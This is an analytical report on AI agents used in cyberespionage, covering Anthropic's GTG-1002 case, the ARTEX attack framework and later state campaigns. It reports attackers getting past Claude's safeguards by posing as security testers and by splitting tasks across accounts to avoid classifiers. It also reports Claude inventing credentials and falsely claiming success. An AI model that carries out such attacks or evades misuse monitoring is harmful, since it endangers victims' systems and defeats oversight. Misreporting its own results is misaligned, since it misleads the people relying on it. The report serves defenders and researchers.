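In its shorter public account, Anthropic estimated that people had to step in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". Tessl's *Anthropic details how attackers are weaponising Claude Code*, a post on a software vendor's blog, gives this as the total for the entire operation. That can't be right if people chose each of the roughly 30 targets, because those choices alone would exceed the total several times over.

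Anthropic's full report sometimes uses "campaign" for the attack on a single target, and the estimate makes more sense that way. People had to choose each target, approve the break-in, approve the use of stolen credentials and decide what data to take. That makes four decisions per target, and a few sensitive systems would bring the number to five or six. If all 30 attacks had been completed, people would have made 120 to 180 decisions. The real number was probably well below that, since most attacks failed, many of them presumably before anyone had credentials or data to decide about.

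The two timed examples give another measure. If we compare the shortest times with each other and the longest times with each other, the person accounts for about three to five percent of the working time. That is less than the 10 to 20 percent of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people across the campaign. The difference may come from work outside the examples, such as choosing targets and checking results. (Other researchers dispute Anthropic's matching claim that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.)

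Time isn't a very good measure of how much the people mattered, though, since two minutes spent approving a break-in could decide whether it happened, while an hour of scanning might turn up nothing. It is a better guide to how many operations one person could supervise. Someone who has to spend ten minutes on an attack every few hours can look after many attacks in a working day. This probably made it practical to target so many organisations at once, even with a low success rate, because a failed attempt took some hours of Claude's time but only a few minutes of an operator's.

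### Records and the handover to other teams

The sixth phase, documentation, went on throughout the campaign. Claude kept structured text files on the services it had discovered, the credentials and data it had collected, the methods that had worked and the progress of each attack. Anthropic describes this work as fully autonomous. The files allowed one operator to take over from another, or the group to resume an attack after an interruption.

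Human hackers also have to write such notes, and may leave something out when they are tired. An agent can produce them as a by-product of its work. The framework could also use the files to plan the next stage.

Anthropic found evidence suggesting that the group handed its access to other teams for "sustained operations" after the first intrusions had achieved their intelligence aims. Anthropic doesn't say what the evidence was, who the other teams were or whether they used AI.

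If the handover happened, it limits what we can conclude from the case about agents' ability to stay in a network. Claude created a back door in at least one example and kept its work going over several days. But after the agents had broken in and done the first round of collection, other teams seem to have taken over the long-term presence that makes a group an advanced *persistent* threat. The group chose this arrangement, so the fact that nobody saw the agents try to stay longer doesn't show that they couldn't have.

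The handover also made the campaign harder to stop. Anthropic could close the group's accounts to cut off its access to Claude, but this wouldn't remove a back door from a victim's database or disable a stolen key. Only the victims could do that, once somebody had told them about the intrusion.

### Claude's false reports

Claude often overstated its findings, so the operators had to check everything it claimed, which slowed them down. Anthropic reports that Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that then didn't work, and that it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it also sometimes reported success when it had failed.

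Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. A false password fails the first time someone tries it, so a framework can detect the error automatically and have the agent look for another. But when an agent labels a public document as secret, someone has to know the subject, or at least search for the document elsewhere, to notice the mistake.

False reports are a particular problem at approval points, where the operator relies on the agent's account of what it has found. If Claude falsely reports that it has access to a valuable database, the operator may approve a risky next step on that basis. Careful checking would help, but in the timed examples a person spent only two to 20 minutes reviewing hours of work. Either the operators did most of their checking at other times, or they often accepted Claude's reports without checking them.

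Anthropic gives no error rate, so we don't know how often Claude invented credentials or whether false reports explain any of the failed intrusions. Anthropic calls the errors an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. That is reasonable for the models of September 2025, but less so for later ones, which may make fewer such errors or check their own work better. Attackers can also tolerate many mistakes when they have 30 targets and each attempt takes little effort, as long as the mistakes don't expose them.

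### How Anthropic found and stopped the campaign

Anthropic uses automated systems to look for misuse. They include classifiers (programs that sort activity into categories such as harmless or suspicious) and rules that look for known patterns. Graham said one of these systems raised an alarm and people then began investigating. This was within two weeks of the group's first confirmed attack.

At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why it had taken that long. Graham answered that the group had hidden where its traffic came from and had split the work into parts that looked harmless separately. According to his written testimony, the group had spread the work across many accounts, each with its own instances of Claude. An investigator looking at one account would have seen only a fragment of an attack, as a subagent did.

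The campaign's scale helped expose it. Anthropic says the attack was detected because it was so sustained. At the attack's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human team could have matched. (Anthropic first published this as "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day.) A group that wanted to stay hidden could tell its agents to work more slowly, but it would lose some of the benefit of using them.

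The investigation lasted ten days. Anthropic worked out the campaign's extent, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate and coordinated with the authorities. It also shared technical details with partners, including other AI developers, so they could look for similar activity. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data.

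Because Anthropic banned the accounts one after another, the group may have kept going for part of those ten days using accounts that Anthropic hadn't yet found. Counting the time before detection, the group had access to Claude for up to about three and a half weeks after its first confirmed attack. In that time it got into a handful of organisations and apparently gave others access to their systems.

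Anthropic then improved its classifiers and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. By June 2026, according to Guru and colleagues, it had also given its most capable models safeguards that block some prohibited requests as they arrive, such as requests to copy out data on a large scale. Anthropic hasn't said whether all the victims removed the intruders, or whether GTG-1002 later used another company's model.

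## How strong is the evidence that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work?

Claude probably carried out most of the individual steps in GTG-1002's intrusions, but the figure of 80 to 90 percent is less certain. It is Anthropic's own estimate, and nobody outside the company has published a check of it. The figure could also have been quite different if Anthropic had counted something else.

### What the figure measures

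In its full report, Anthropic credits Claude with about 80 to 90 percent of "all tactical work". Anthropic's shorter accompanying post says that AI performed 80 to 90 percent "of the campaign". That is a much broader claim, because a campaign also includes building the framework, choosing the targets and using the stolen data. People built the framework and chose the targets, and Anthropic doesn't say what became of the data, so its evidence could support only the narrower claim.

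Anthropic inferred the figure from the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but hasn't explained how it turned these into a percentage. Its logs would record what Claude did in great detail, but much less of what the operators did away from Claude, such as reading a victim's documents, typing commands in another window or discussing which target to try next. Any work missing from the logs was therefore mostly human, so the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

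The speed of the requests is also weaker evidence than it looks. Several requests per second mean that software was sending them, but that software could have been a fixed script. To show that Claude was choosing the steps, someone would have to check whether each request followed from the result of the last. Anthropic's investigators could do this, but the company hasn't published any of the logs.

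The numbers also don't fit together well. Anthropic puts the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", which looks like the remainder after Claude's 80 to 90 percent. But the human tasks it lists, starting the campaign and approving important moves, aren't tactical work. If people did nothing else, Claude did nearly all the tactical work, and the 80 to 90 percent is its share of some larger total that Anthropic hasn't defined.

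### Other ways of counting

The two timed examples from the campaign, a break-in and a theft from a database, allow a rough check. In the break-in, the person worked for two to ten minutes and Claude for one to four hours. The person's share of the combined working time was therefore between 0.8 percent (two minutes and four hours) and 14 percent (ten minutes and one hour). The same calculation for the database theft gives 1.4 to 14 percent. Claude's share of the time was therefore between 86 and 99 percent, and it was as low as 86 percent only if the longest human time went with the shortest Claude time.

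The examples may leave out some human time. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that a person reviewed the list of a target's systems before Claude tested them. The human tasks in the timed break-in don't include that review.

Counting steps gives a lower share than counting time. Anthropic lists 14 actions by Claude and two by the person in the break-in, which makes Claude's share 88 percent. In the database theft, it lists nine and two, or 82 percent. Both results fall within the published range of 80 to 90 percent, but that may be a coincidence, since the count depends on how finely the list divides the work. Reassigning a single step can also change the result substantially. Anthropic lists Claude as downloading the stolen data, but a person directed the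 final download in the cloud intrusion that Guru and colleagues described in June 2026. If a person also did so in the database theft, Claude's share of the steps there would fall from 82 to 73 percent.

If we measure the work by counting individual requests, the human share is close to zero. An attack with 1,000 requests and six human decisions would be more than 99 percent AI. But that count gives a single probe of a server the same weight as the decision to break into a government ministry.

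A fourth method is to estimate how much skilled labour the group saved. Klein and his colleague Graham both put this at the work of about ten people. If one operator with Claude did the work of ten people, Claude supplied about 90 percent of the labour. This assumes that a human team would have attacked the same 30 or so organisations, but it might well have skipped the least promising ones.

The figure also leaves out the work of building the framework, which Klein called "human intensive" and the hardest part of the system to create. Anthropic hasn't said how long that work took, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose four programmers spent three months building the framework, and one operator then used it for a month in place of ten people. Claude would have supplied ten months of labour and people 13, so Claude's share would be 43 percent. After a year of use, Claude would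 have supplied 120 months and people 24, and its share would be 83 percent. GTG-1002 attacked for only a few weeks before Anthropic closed its accounts, so building the framework may have been a large part of the total work. AI's share would rise if the group reused the framework with another model.

### The objections of November 2025

Many security researchers were sceptical when Anthropic announced the campaign. Some of their objections concern the 80 to 90 percent figure, while others are about whether the campaign mattered or whether Anthropic had given outsiders enough information to judge its claims.

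Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files, that defenders can look for on their own systems. A specialist in offensive security who writes as djnn made the same complaint in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* and added that little in the report could be verified. The Stack pointed out that Volexity had published indicators with its report on UTA0388, the group OpenAI also caught using ChatGPT.

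Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to release them publicly. Sharing them helps the recipients protect themselves, but it doesn't help anyone else judge the report. Even public indicators would have done little to establish how much of the work AI did, since they rarely show who or what chose the commands.

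Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked for more useful evidence, including prompts, code samples, failures and how often people had stepped in. She also asked which tasks AI had accelerated and which the group could have done with standard tools. This matters for the percentage because a network scanner does most of the scanning whether a person or Claude starts it. A human hacker with good scripts might also appear to do only a small part of the tactical work.

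Other critics put more weight on the attackers' use of ordinary tools. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* quotes Beaumont as saying the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". It also reports that researchers had found that agents could not complete multi-step tasks without human input and were not much better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools.

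Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, replied that the innovation was the framework, so the use of open-source tools was to be expected. He thought the campaign looked more like a research project on using AI for espionage than a regular intelligence operation. His point about the framework is a good answer to the complaint about novelty, because someone still has to decide what to scan and what to do with the result, and if Claude did that, it did something the scanner couldn't. But it doesn't answer Easterly, because without the logs we can't tell how many of Claude's steps involved such decisions.

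Anthropic's figure is the share of the work that Claude did, and Claude could do 90 percent of the work and do much of it badly. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had invented credentials and that only a handful of intrusions succeeded. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him, from an interview with Ars Technica, asking why the models gave the attackers what they wanted "90% of the time", which Anthropic hadn't claimed. To get Claude to cooperate, the operators had posed as security testers.

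The low success rate is a fair reason to doubt that the campaign was very effective. But Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, said in March 2026 that his reaction to Anthropic's report was that the operation had worked, according to Joyce Cyber's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026). Both views could be right, since a spy agency may be happy with a few good break-ins out of 30.

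The failed attacks may also have raised the percentage. If most attacks ended before the group got in, much of the tactical work was probably scanning and testing from outside, which is the easiest part to automate. The average for the whole campaign could then be high even if people did much more of the work inside the few networks the group entered. Anthropic hasn't published separate percentages for successful and failed attacks.

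Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, a cybersecurity researcher, called the announcement a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of trying to scare people so that governments would regulate open models "out of existence". Meta had published open-weight models of its own, so LeCun also had a stake in the issue. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's head of security had claimed a Claude model could find complex security flaws with simple prompts, but in his example the model had apparently made up both the flaw and the fix.

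Anthropic benefits if people think its models are powerful and that it is good at catching misuse. But it also admitted that spies had used its product to break into government agencies, and it volunteered Claude's false reports and the low number of successes. A company that only wanted to advertise would probably have left those out. That benefit is still a good reason not to rely on a number that only Anthropic can calculate.

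The day after the announcement, Anthropic corrected the request rate, lowering it by roughly a factor of a thousand. It left the 80 to 90 percent estimate unchanged, although that estimate rests partly on how fast the requests came. The error may have been only a slip in the summary, since several requests per second are still too many for a person to type. But it shows that Anthropic published one of the most striking numbers in the announcement without checking it carefully.

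### What later evidence adds

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published details that answer some of Easterly's questions. They trace Claude's route through one victim's cloud network and say that Claude decided what to probe next without waiting for an operator. This makes it harder to argue that Claude was only a new front end for old scanners. But they don't repeat the percentage or explain how Anthropic arrived at it. Klein is also one of the three authors, so this is a fuller account from the same source.

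Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. In most of the operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people still set the targets and reviewed what to take. In one criminal case, agents did "nearly all of the work" of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours. If lone criminals could do this in 2026, it is easier to believe that a well-resourced state group did something similar a few months earlier.

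Outsiders' observations provide a check on some of this evidence. Anthropic included indicators of compromise for a Russian espionage group it calls GTG-20006, and Microsoft had separately described how the group attacked guests through hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of the attacks, but not necessarily its account of how much of the work AI did.

Reports from other firms address that question more directly. The transcripts from the Vapor Panda campaign show a similar division of labour between agents and a person. The agent that Unit 42 found on an exposed server started attacks without human intervention and may have taken a large share of the actions in that campaign, but only the hacker's manual attacks succeeded.

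In these cases, firms other than Anthropic saw agents other than Claude run long parts of an intrusion. This makes it believable that AI did "most of the steps" in GTG-1002 too, but it can't confirm the 80 to 90 percent figure, because the operations, models and operators were different.

The House Committee on Homeland Security's (2025) letter asking Anthropic to testify took its description of the campaign from Anthropic's report, so it adds no evidence either. No outside investigator has published an analysis of the logs, and since Anthropic hasn't named the victims, nobody can ask them what they saw. An independent auditor could settle much of this by sampling sessions and recording whether a person or the AI chose each step, without exposing the victims or teaching anyone how to attack.

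### How typical the campaign was

Even if the figure is right for GTG-1002, most attackers who used Claude at the time used it to prepare attacks rather than carry them out. The best evidence for this is Guru and colleagues' year-long study of 832 banned accounts. Anthropic summarized each account's activity, extracted the attacker's methods and matched them to the ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations.

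Only 54 accounts (6.5 percent) had used Claude for lateral movement, which made up 0.7 percent of the observations. Both figures are probably too high as a measure of what agents did, because asking Claude for advice on moving through a network can be counted the same way as having Claude do it.

The 832 accounts aren't a random sample. Anthropic had to notice the misuse, and then chose accounts for which it had enough detail to identify the methods. An attacker who runs an agent for days leaves far more detail than one who asks a few questions, so the sample may contain too many heavy users. It can't include groups that Anthropic missed or that used other models. The study also treats each account as one attacker, although a group like GTG-1002 can spread its work over many accounts.

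The study's most prominent finding is that the share of accounts Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Anthropic rated them on the same risk scale on which GTG-1002 scored 100. The scale gives up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for the actual or possible damage. Guru and colleagues add the points instead of multiplying them so that an account with working malware but no known victim still gets a substantial score. They say the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

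So the rise from 33 to 56 percent doesn't mean that successful attacks, or attacks run by agents, became 1.7 times as common. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The methods changed much less than the ratings. The median number of techniques per account stayed the same, looking up accounts on a victim's network became 8.9 percent more frequent, and developing malware and other capabilities became 12 percent less frequent. This is a modest shift towards work inside networks. If many accounts had scores just below the line for medium risk, that shift could have moved a lot of them over it.

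Claude graded the attackers' technical skill from their prompts and the tools they ran, and Anthropic's automated classifiers supplied part of the score for damage. To test whether Claude's grades had distorted the results, Guru and colleagues removed the skill component. The ranking of the accounts hardly changed (its correlation with the original was 0.96), and the top six stayed in the same order. This is reassuring about the ranking, but it doesn't rule out errors in the other components or a change over the year in how the classifiers scored similar behaviour.

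Some of the evidence is also circular. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker, since the 54 accounts that used it had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. But lateral movement is also one of the activities their scoring weights most heavily, so the scoring itself produces part of that difference. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches isn't independent evidence, because the analysis it used came from Anthropic and covered 11 months of the same data.

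The later cases have a similar selection problem. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked them as the most notable and novel. They show that more attackers had begun to work as GTG-1002 did, but not what proportion of attackers, or of state hacking groups, had.

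## How do hacking groups use agent frameworks to run many intrusions at once?

GTG-1002's programmers built their own agent framework, which Klein thought was the hardest part of the system to create. Other hacking groups have downloaded ready-made frameworks. The best known, ARTEX, came out in July 2026 and can work on many organisations at once. In autumn 2026, at least two groups linked to the Chinese state used it against hundreds of organisations. They broke into some of them, but published figures for how many differ widely.

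A programmer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub as a tool for authorised security testing. Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide* reports that on 8 October the programmer condemned its misuse, denied any part in the attacks and said public updates would end. The code disappeared from GitHub that month, but others had already copied it. The security firm Infrawatch counted more than 130 variants in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). The Chinese security firm ThreatBook, which claims to own the program, offers a commercial version called ARTEX Pro. Microsoft doesn't link ThreatBook to the attacks.

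CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that it had seen about 45 attacks by agents in September and 126 in October, with the month not quite over, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The count may have risen partly because ARTEX is easy to recognise.

### How ARTEX divides the work

The operator chooses a language model, which can come from almost any developer, and specifies the systems to attack. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* (2026), a Japanese article on Microsoft's analysis of the program, describes the steps that follow. A "goal model" breaks the task into objectives that the system can verify. A planner agent reviews the findings so far and issues short instructions. Worker agents carry these out with a command shell and attack tools, then record the results. The planner chooses the next step after each new result until the agents reach the objective or hit a limit. A reporter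 agent then writes up the flaws and the steps for reproducing each one, as in a commercial penetration test report.

ARTEX's design is better suited to tactical tasks than to the larger goal they serve. If a government's hackers had pointed it at the fisheries ministry, "Get administrator access to the mail server" would have been a better objective than "Find the smallest quota the minister would accept." The framework can check whether a login works, but no tool can confirm that a memo contains the real figure.

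The agents keep their findings in a knowledge graph, a database that stores items such as servers, flaws and passwords along with the links between them. This shared record lets them work in parallel, whereas a single agent keeps its findings in one long transcript and does one thing at a time. With ARTEX, one worker can test the ministry's website while another examines its remote-access server, and neither has to read the other's transcript. If the first worker finds a password in a configuration file, the planner can immediately have others try it on the remote-access server and the mail server.

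The record also makes it easy to try another way in. If the remote-access server has no usable flaw, that result goes into the record and the planner picks another lead. An agent described as having "adapted" may have done only this.

Extra agents can speed up a single intrusion only so much, because many steps depend on earlier ones. An agent can't try a password before finding it, for example. But an attack on a fisheries ministry doesn't depend on an attack on a bank in another country, so the framework can run both at once. Attacking ten times as many targets therefore takes roughly ten times as much model use, but not ten times as many days.

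ARTEX comes with 13 basic tools, and attackers often add more. Microsoft found no new attack techniques in it.

Most of the evidence about such frameworks comes from firms that sell defences against them. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, by Lin, Jones and colleagues, instead reports a test of AI systems and security professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own framework, ARTEMIS, creates subagents as needed and automatically sorts the flaws they report. It placed second among ten professionals and seven AI systems, ahead of at least nine of the professionals. Looking for flaws with the owner's permission is easier than breaking in and staying hidden, but the result makes it more plausible that a framework can do the work of a competent hacker in the early stages of an intrusion.

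### Vapor Panda: more than 200 organisations in 11 days

Vapor Panda started using ARTEX on 17 October 2026. CrowdStrike found that over the next 11 days, the group used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. If one person had supervised all of this for eight hours a day, they would have had about 26 minutes for each organisation. There may have been several operators, but even three would have had less than an hour and a half between them for each target.

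Vapor Panda's targets included foreign ministries in Latin America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, as well as telecommunications companies. In one European country, the group targeted the foreign ministry, the presidency and the prime minister's office. It also attacked 19 organisations in the United States, in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy. CrowdStrike had not seen the group use AI tools before, and its earlier targets were less varied. The group may have widened its range because each attempt now takes less effort.

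The number of successful attacks is less clear. In its report of 29 October, CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations, where they installed a back door called BloodAlchemy. It saw password spraying (trying likely passwords on many accounts) against at least 12 others. But the firm told CyberScoop that about 140 organisations had been compromised. The Vanguard USA explains that this figure, roughly 70 percent of the targets, combines confirmed compromises with cases where CrowdStrike had only "moderate confidence" that an intrusion had succeeded.

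Vapor Panda got into at least nine of its 200 targets and possibly as many as 140, a success rate of between about 5 and 70 percent. GTG-1002 got into only a handful of about 30 targets, so if the higher figure is right, either agents had become much better at breaking in within a year or Vapor Panda had chosen much easier targets. The count of 140 isn't reliable, though, because some of CrowdStrike's evidence for the less certain cases may come from transcripts it recovered from the operation, and agents often overstate their successes.

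Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a person at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. That is more than 37 times as many commands, but not necessarily 37 times as much work, because some commands accomplish more than others. Several agents were issuing commands in parallel, and trial and error produces many that achieve nothing.

In one intrusion, the planning agents took in about 1.4 billion input tokens (a token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than an English word). A model has to take in its instructions and the relevant findings again each time it makes a decision, so the total doesn't measure how much the agents collected about the victim. If each decision took 50,000 tokens, 1.4 billion would be enough for 28,000 decisions.

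In an attack on a Greek government body, the agent combined leads from separate sources. The operator gave it a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, which contained keys that the organisation had probably never replaced. According to Help Net Security, the agent used them to pass as an administrator and read mailboxes. In one user's sent mail, it found settings for the organisation's VPN, which lets staff connect from outside. It used these settings and another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 leak, to reach the internal network.

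The agent worked out how the pieces fit together, but people had supplied two of them. A state group that has collected stolen files for years can give its agents a head start that a newcomer with the same software wouldn't have.

### Storm-0940 and the backup service

Storm-0940 is Microsoft's name for a group aligned with the Chinese state that has been active since 2021 and mainly steals data. Microsoft reported in October 2026 that the group had been using ARTEX since September against hundreds of organisations, and that most of the attempts had failed. (Beijing regularly denies conducting or condoning such thefts, as CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* notes.)

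The group's most serious attack went through ConnectWise, a company that sells software to firms that manage other businesses' IT. Its Cloud Backup product copies customers' data from Microsoft 365, so it has standing permission to enter each customer's "tenant", the part of Microsoft's cloud that belongs to that customer. Anyone with Cloud Backup's credentials could therefore request access to the tenants without a user signing in.

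Storm-0940 obtained such credentials. Microsoft says the group then used ARTEX to attack ConnectWise's customers, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). It is unclear from this account whether agents had any part in the original theft, which made all the later steps possible.

The group tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, but some reports describe all of them as breached. Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA para vulnerar a* (2026) says in its headline that the hackers breached more than 2,250 companies. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) summarises an FBI alert that also describes the compromise as giving access to that many tenants. But the Microsoft passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) refers only to attempted sign-ins. The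 security firm Huntress confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 customers, but it may not have been able to see every tenant, so the true number could be higher.

Microsoft puts the rate at 2,900 attempts a minute. At that rate, one attempt on each tenant would take about 47 seconds, which an ordinary script could manage. The agents did more interesting work after a successful sign-in, when they explored the customer's systems, changed the credentials of other programs and tried to give accounts more permissions. The right next step in that work depends on what the agent finds, which differs between customers.

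Microsoft also reports that a seemingly unrelated burst of failed logins a few days earlier peaked at 2,900 a minute. Between 10 and 14 October, the group's machines tried passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations and failed more than 151,000 times, or about 460 times per account. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports that Microsoft saw no successful login from this attack.

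In several other cases, Storm-0940 went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework to their* (2026) describes these cases and the failed password attack as if one had led to the other. The three-hour figure reflects the group's quick successes, not its average attempt.

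GTG-1002's agents took one to four hours to scan a target, break in and list the internal services, so three hours isn't obviously faster. The comparison is rough because the two measurements start and end at different points, but it suggests that speed changed less after 2025 than the number of groups that could work this way and the number of targets they could take on.

Times also depend heavily on which part of an intrusion someone measures. Microsoft's fastest example took five minutes, but the agent didn't have to break in. It searched public code on GitHub for secrets that programmers had left there and used them to take data from a cloud store for keys and passwords. In the campaign against schools and universities that Kaspersky described, the attackers got in by hand and later installed the program that carried out the agent's commands. The agent needed two minutes to secure its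 access and survey the machine, but about five hours to map the network. A few days later it moved to other machines, collected passwords and copied a database in less than an hour. The whole process, from the agent's installation to control of the administrators' accounts, took three to four days.

### Other groups, and the attack on the European Commission

In November 2026, Microsoft named six groups that had added ARTEX to their tools: Storm-0940, the Chinese groups Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, the North Korean groups Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, and Storm-3358. Infosecurity Magazine lists Storm-3358 among the Chinese-linked groups. But Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) describes it as financially motivated and, citing The Register, places it in Cambodia, so it probably doesn't belong in a count of state groups.

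Salt Typhoon is the best known of them. By December 2024, before ARTEX existed, it had broken into at least eight US telecommunications companies, where it stole call records and listened to the calls of people in government and politics. A group can also add a program to its toolkit without running a campaign with it. Microsoft's list is good evidence that experienced state groups find ARTEX useful, but it doesn't establish that they trust it with their most valuable operations.

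Anyone can download ARTEX, so finding it in an attack doesn't show that a state was behind it. CrowdStrike thinks a lone, financially motivated hacker probably used it to steal customer data from South Korean banks in September and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that two victims disclosed breaches affecting 25,000 and 40,000 people.

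The European Commission detected a cyberattack on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it publicly on 19 November, after Politico reported it. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called it "an AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). He did not name the tool or the attacker.

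An EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions' networks, had identified ARTEX as the program used in the attack, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*. In early November, CERT-EU had called it "highly likely" that attackers had used ARTEX against bodies it protects, but it didn't say which ones. ARTEX was therefore probably the tool used, and there is no public evidence that a state was responsible.

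Some of the European Commission's internal applications, mainly for human resources, were down for around ten days, partly because the Commission took some offline as a precaution. The Commission found no sign of a breach affecting its staff as a whole. It later warned users of EU Academy, a public training website, that attackers had taken names and email addresses, according to Associated Press' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026).

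### The Taiwan intrusion of July 2026

Hackers can also run many agents at once without a framework built for attacks. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported on an intrusion that the Israeli security firm Dream had reconstructed from an online archive of 1,395 files. The attackers had built their system from Hermes and OpenClaw, two free, general-purpose agent programs.

The operation lasted four days in early July and used up to eight agents in parallel. Tom's Hardware (2026), summarising the newspaper's article, reports that the agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 user accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers then targeted a nuclear safety agency, at least seven energy companies and some government suppliers. It isn't clear how many of these they got into.

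Dream found that the system ranked possible lines of attack and reranked them as new evidence came in. When a technique failed, the system assigned another agent to search the internet and develop an alternative, so it wasn't limited to the leads already on its list. This is some of the better evidence that agents can respond to an obstacle nobody had prepared them for, though it comes from one firm's reading of the attackers' files.

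The attribution is fairly weak. Dream didn't name a hacking group or a responsible government. It saw a "high probability" of a connection to China because the operators communicated in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Most people who write Simplified Chinese don't work for a government, though. Stealing personnel records and probing energy companies would fit a state's interests, but a criminal might also want to sell such data.

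Dream didn't name the victim either, saying only that it had notified a country in the Asia-Pacific region. The Financial Times identified the victim as Taiwan, citing a person who knew about the incident. The stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, which fits Taiwan but also Hong Kong and Macau. Taiwan's digital ministry declined to comment.

Dream's researchers called the intrusion the first observed "end-to-end" autonomous cyberattack on a government. The files could well support that description if it means that agents carried out every stage, from mapping the network to taking the data. That would not rule out human involvement, since the archive contained messages between operators, and somebody built the system and presumably chose the target. To place the case at the highest of the four degrees of involvement, we would need to know whether anyone approved steps or gave new instructions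 during those four days.

More than two months later, Google analyst Rohit Nambiar said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking with no human in the loop, according to iTnews. He may not have had the Taiwan case in mind, or he may have been using a stricter definition than Dream.

### Why fast agents are easy to notice

Agents that work at this speed leave many traces. ARTEX sends bursts of varied requests, retries failed attacks within moments and sends more agents to the next stage as soon as an attack succeeds. By default it does nothing to disguise this activity. Google's subsidiary Mandiant found that ARTEX leaves its own name in files and accounts, and that its trial and error can leave hundreds of log entries. An operator can change the address the traffic comes from, but that doesn't change the pattern of requests.

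In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion about agent frameworks in general. It wrote that they "trade stealth for speed" because they generate heavy traffic and interact with almost everything they find, Help Net Security reports. A careful human intruder in the fisheries ministry might try one password and wait a day. An agent that tries it on every machine within a minute will learn more but give the ministry many more chances to notice.

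Kaspersky's researchers thought that agents did not yet pose fundamentally new problems for detection, because the victim's machine receives the same kinds of commands that human hackers have used for years. Security software that recognises those commands should still work where it is installed, but a Vapor Panda operator told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's software.

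Setting off alerts is also less of a problem for an attacker who finishes quickly. If a security team doesn't read an alert until the next morning, an intruder who needs three hours to get privileged access will already have it. A group with 200 targets can also be caught at many of them and still succeed at others, as long as the defenders don't share what they have learned fast enough to protect the rest. This applies more to stealing data quickly than to monitoring a ministry's communications for years, where one alert could end access that the group spent months obtaining.

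Defenders can also exploit how the agents behave. Microsoft recommends decoy systems and false credentials, which an agent that probes everything is likely to try. Another method is to plant false evidence of success. ARTEX works towards objectives that it can check, so its agents may stop before they have achieved anything if a check wrongly shows that they have succeeded. Microsoft found that such measures reduced attack traffic and made detection more accurate.

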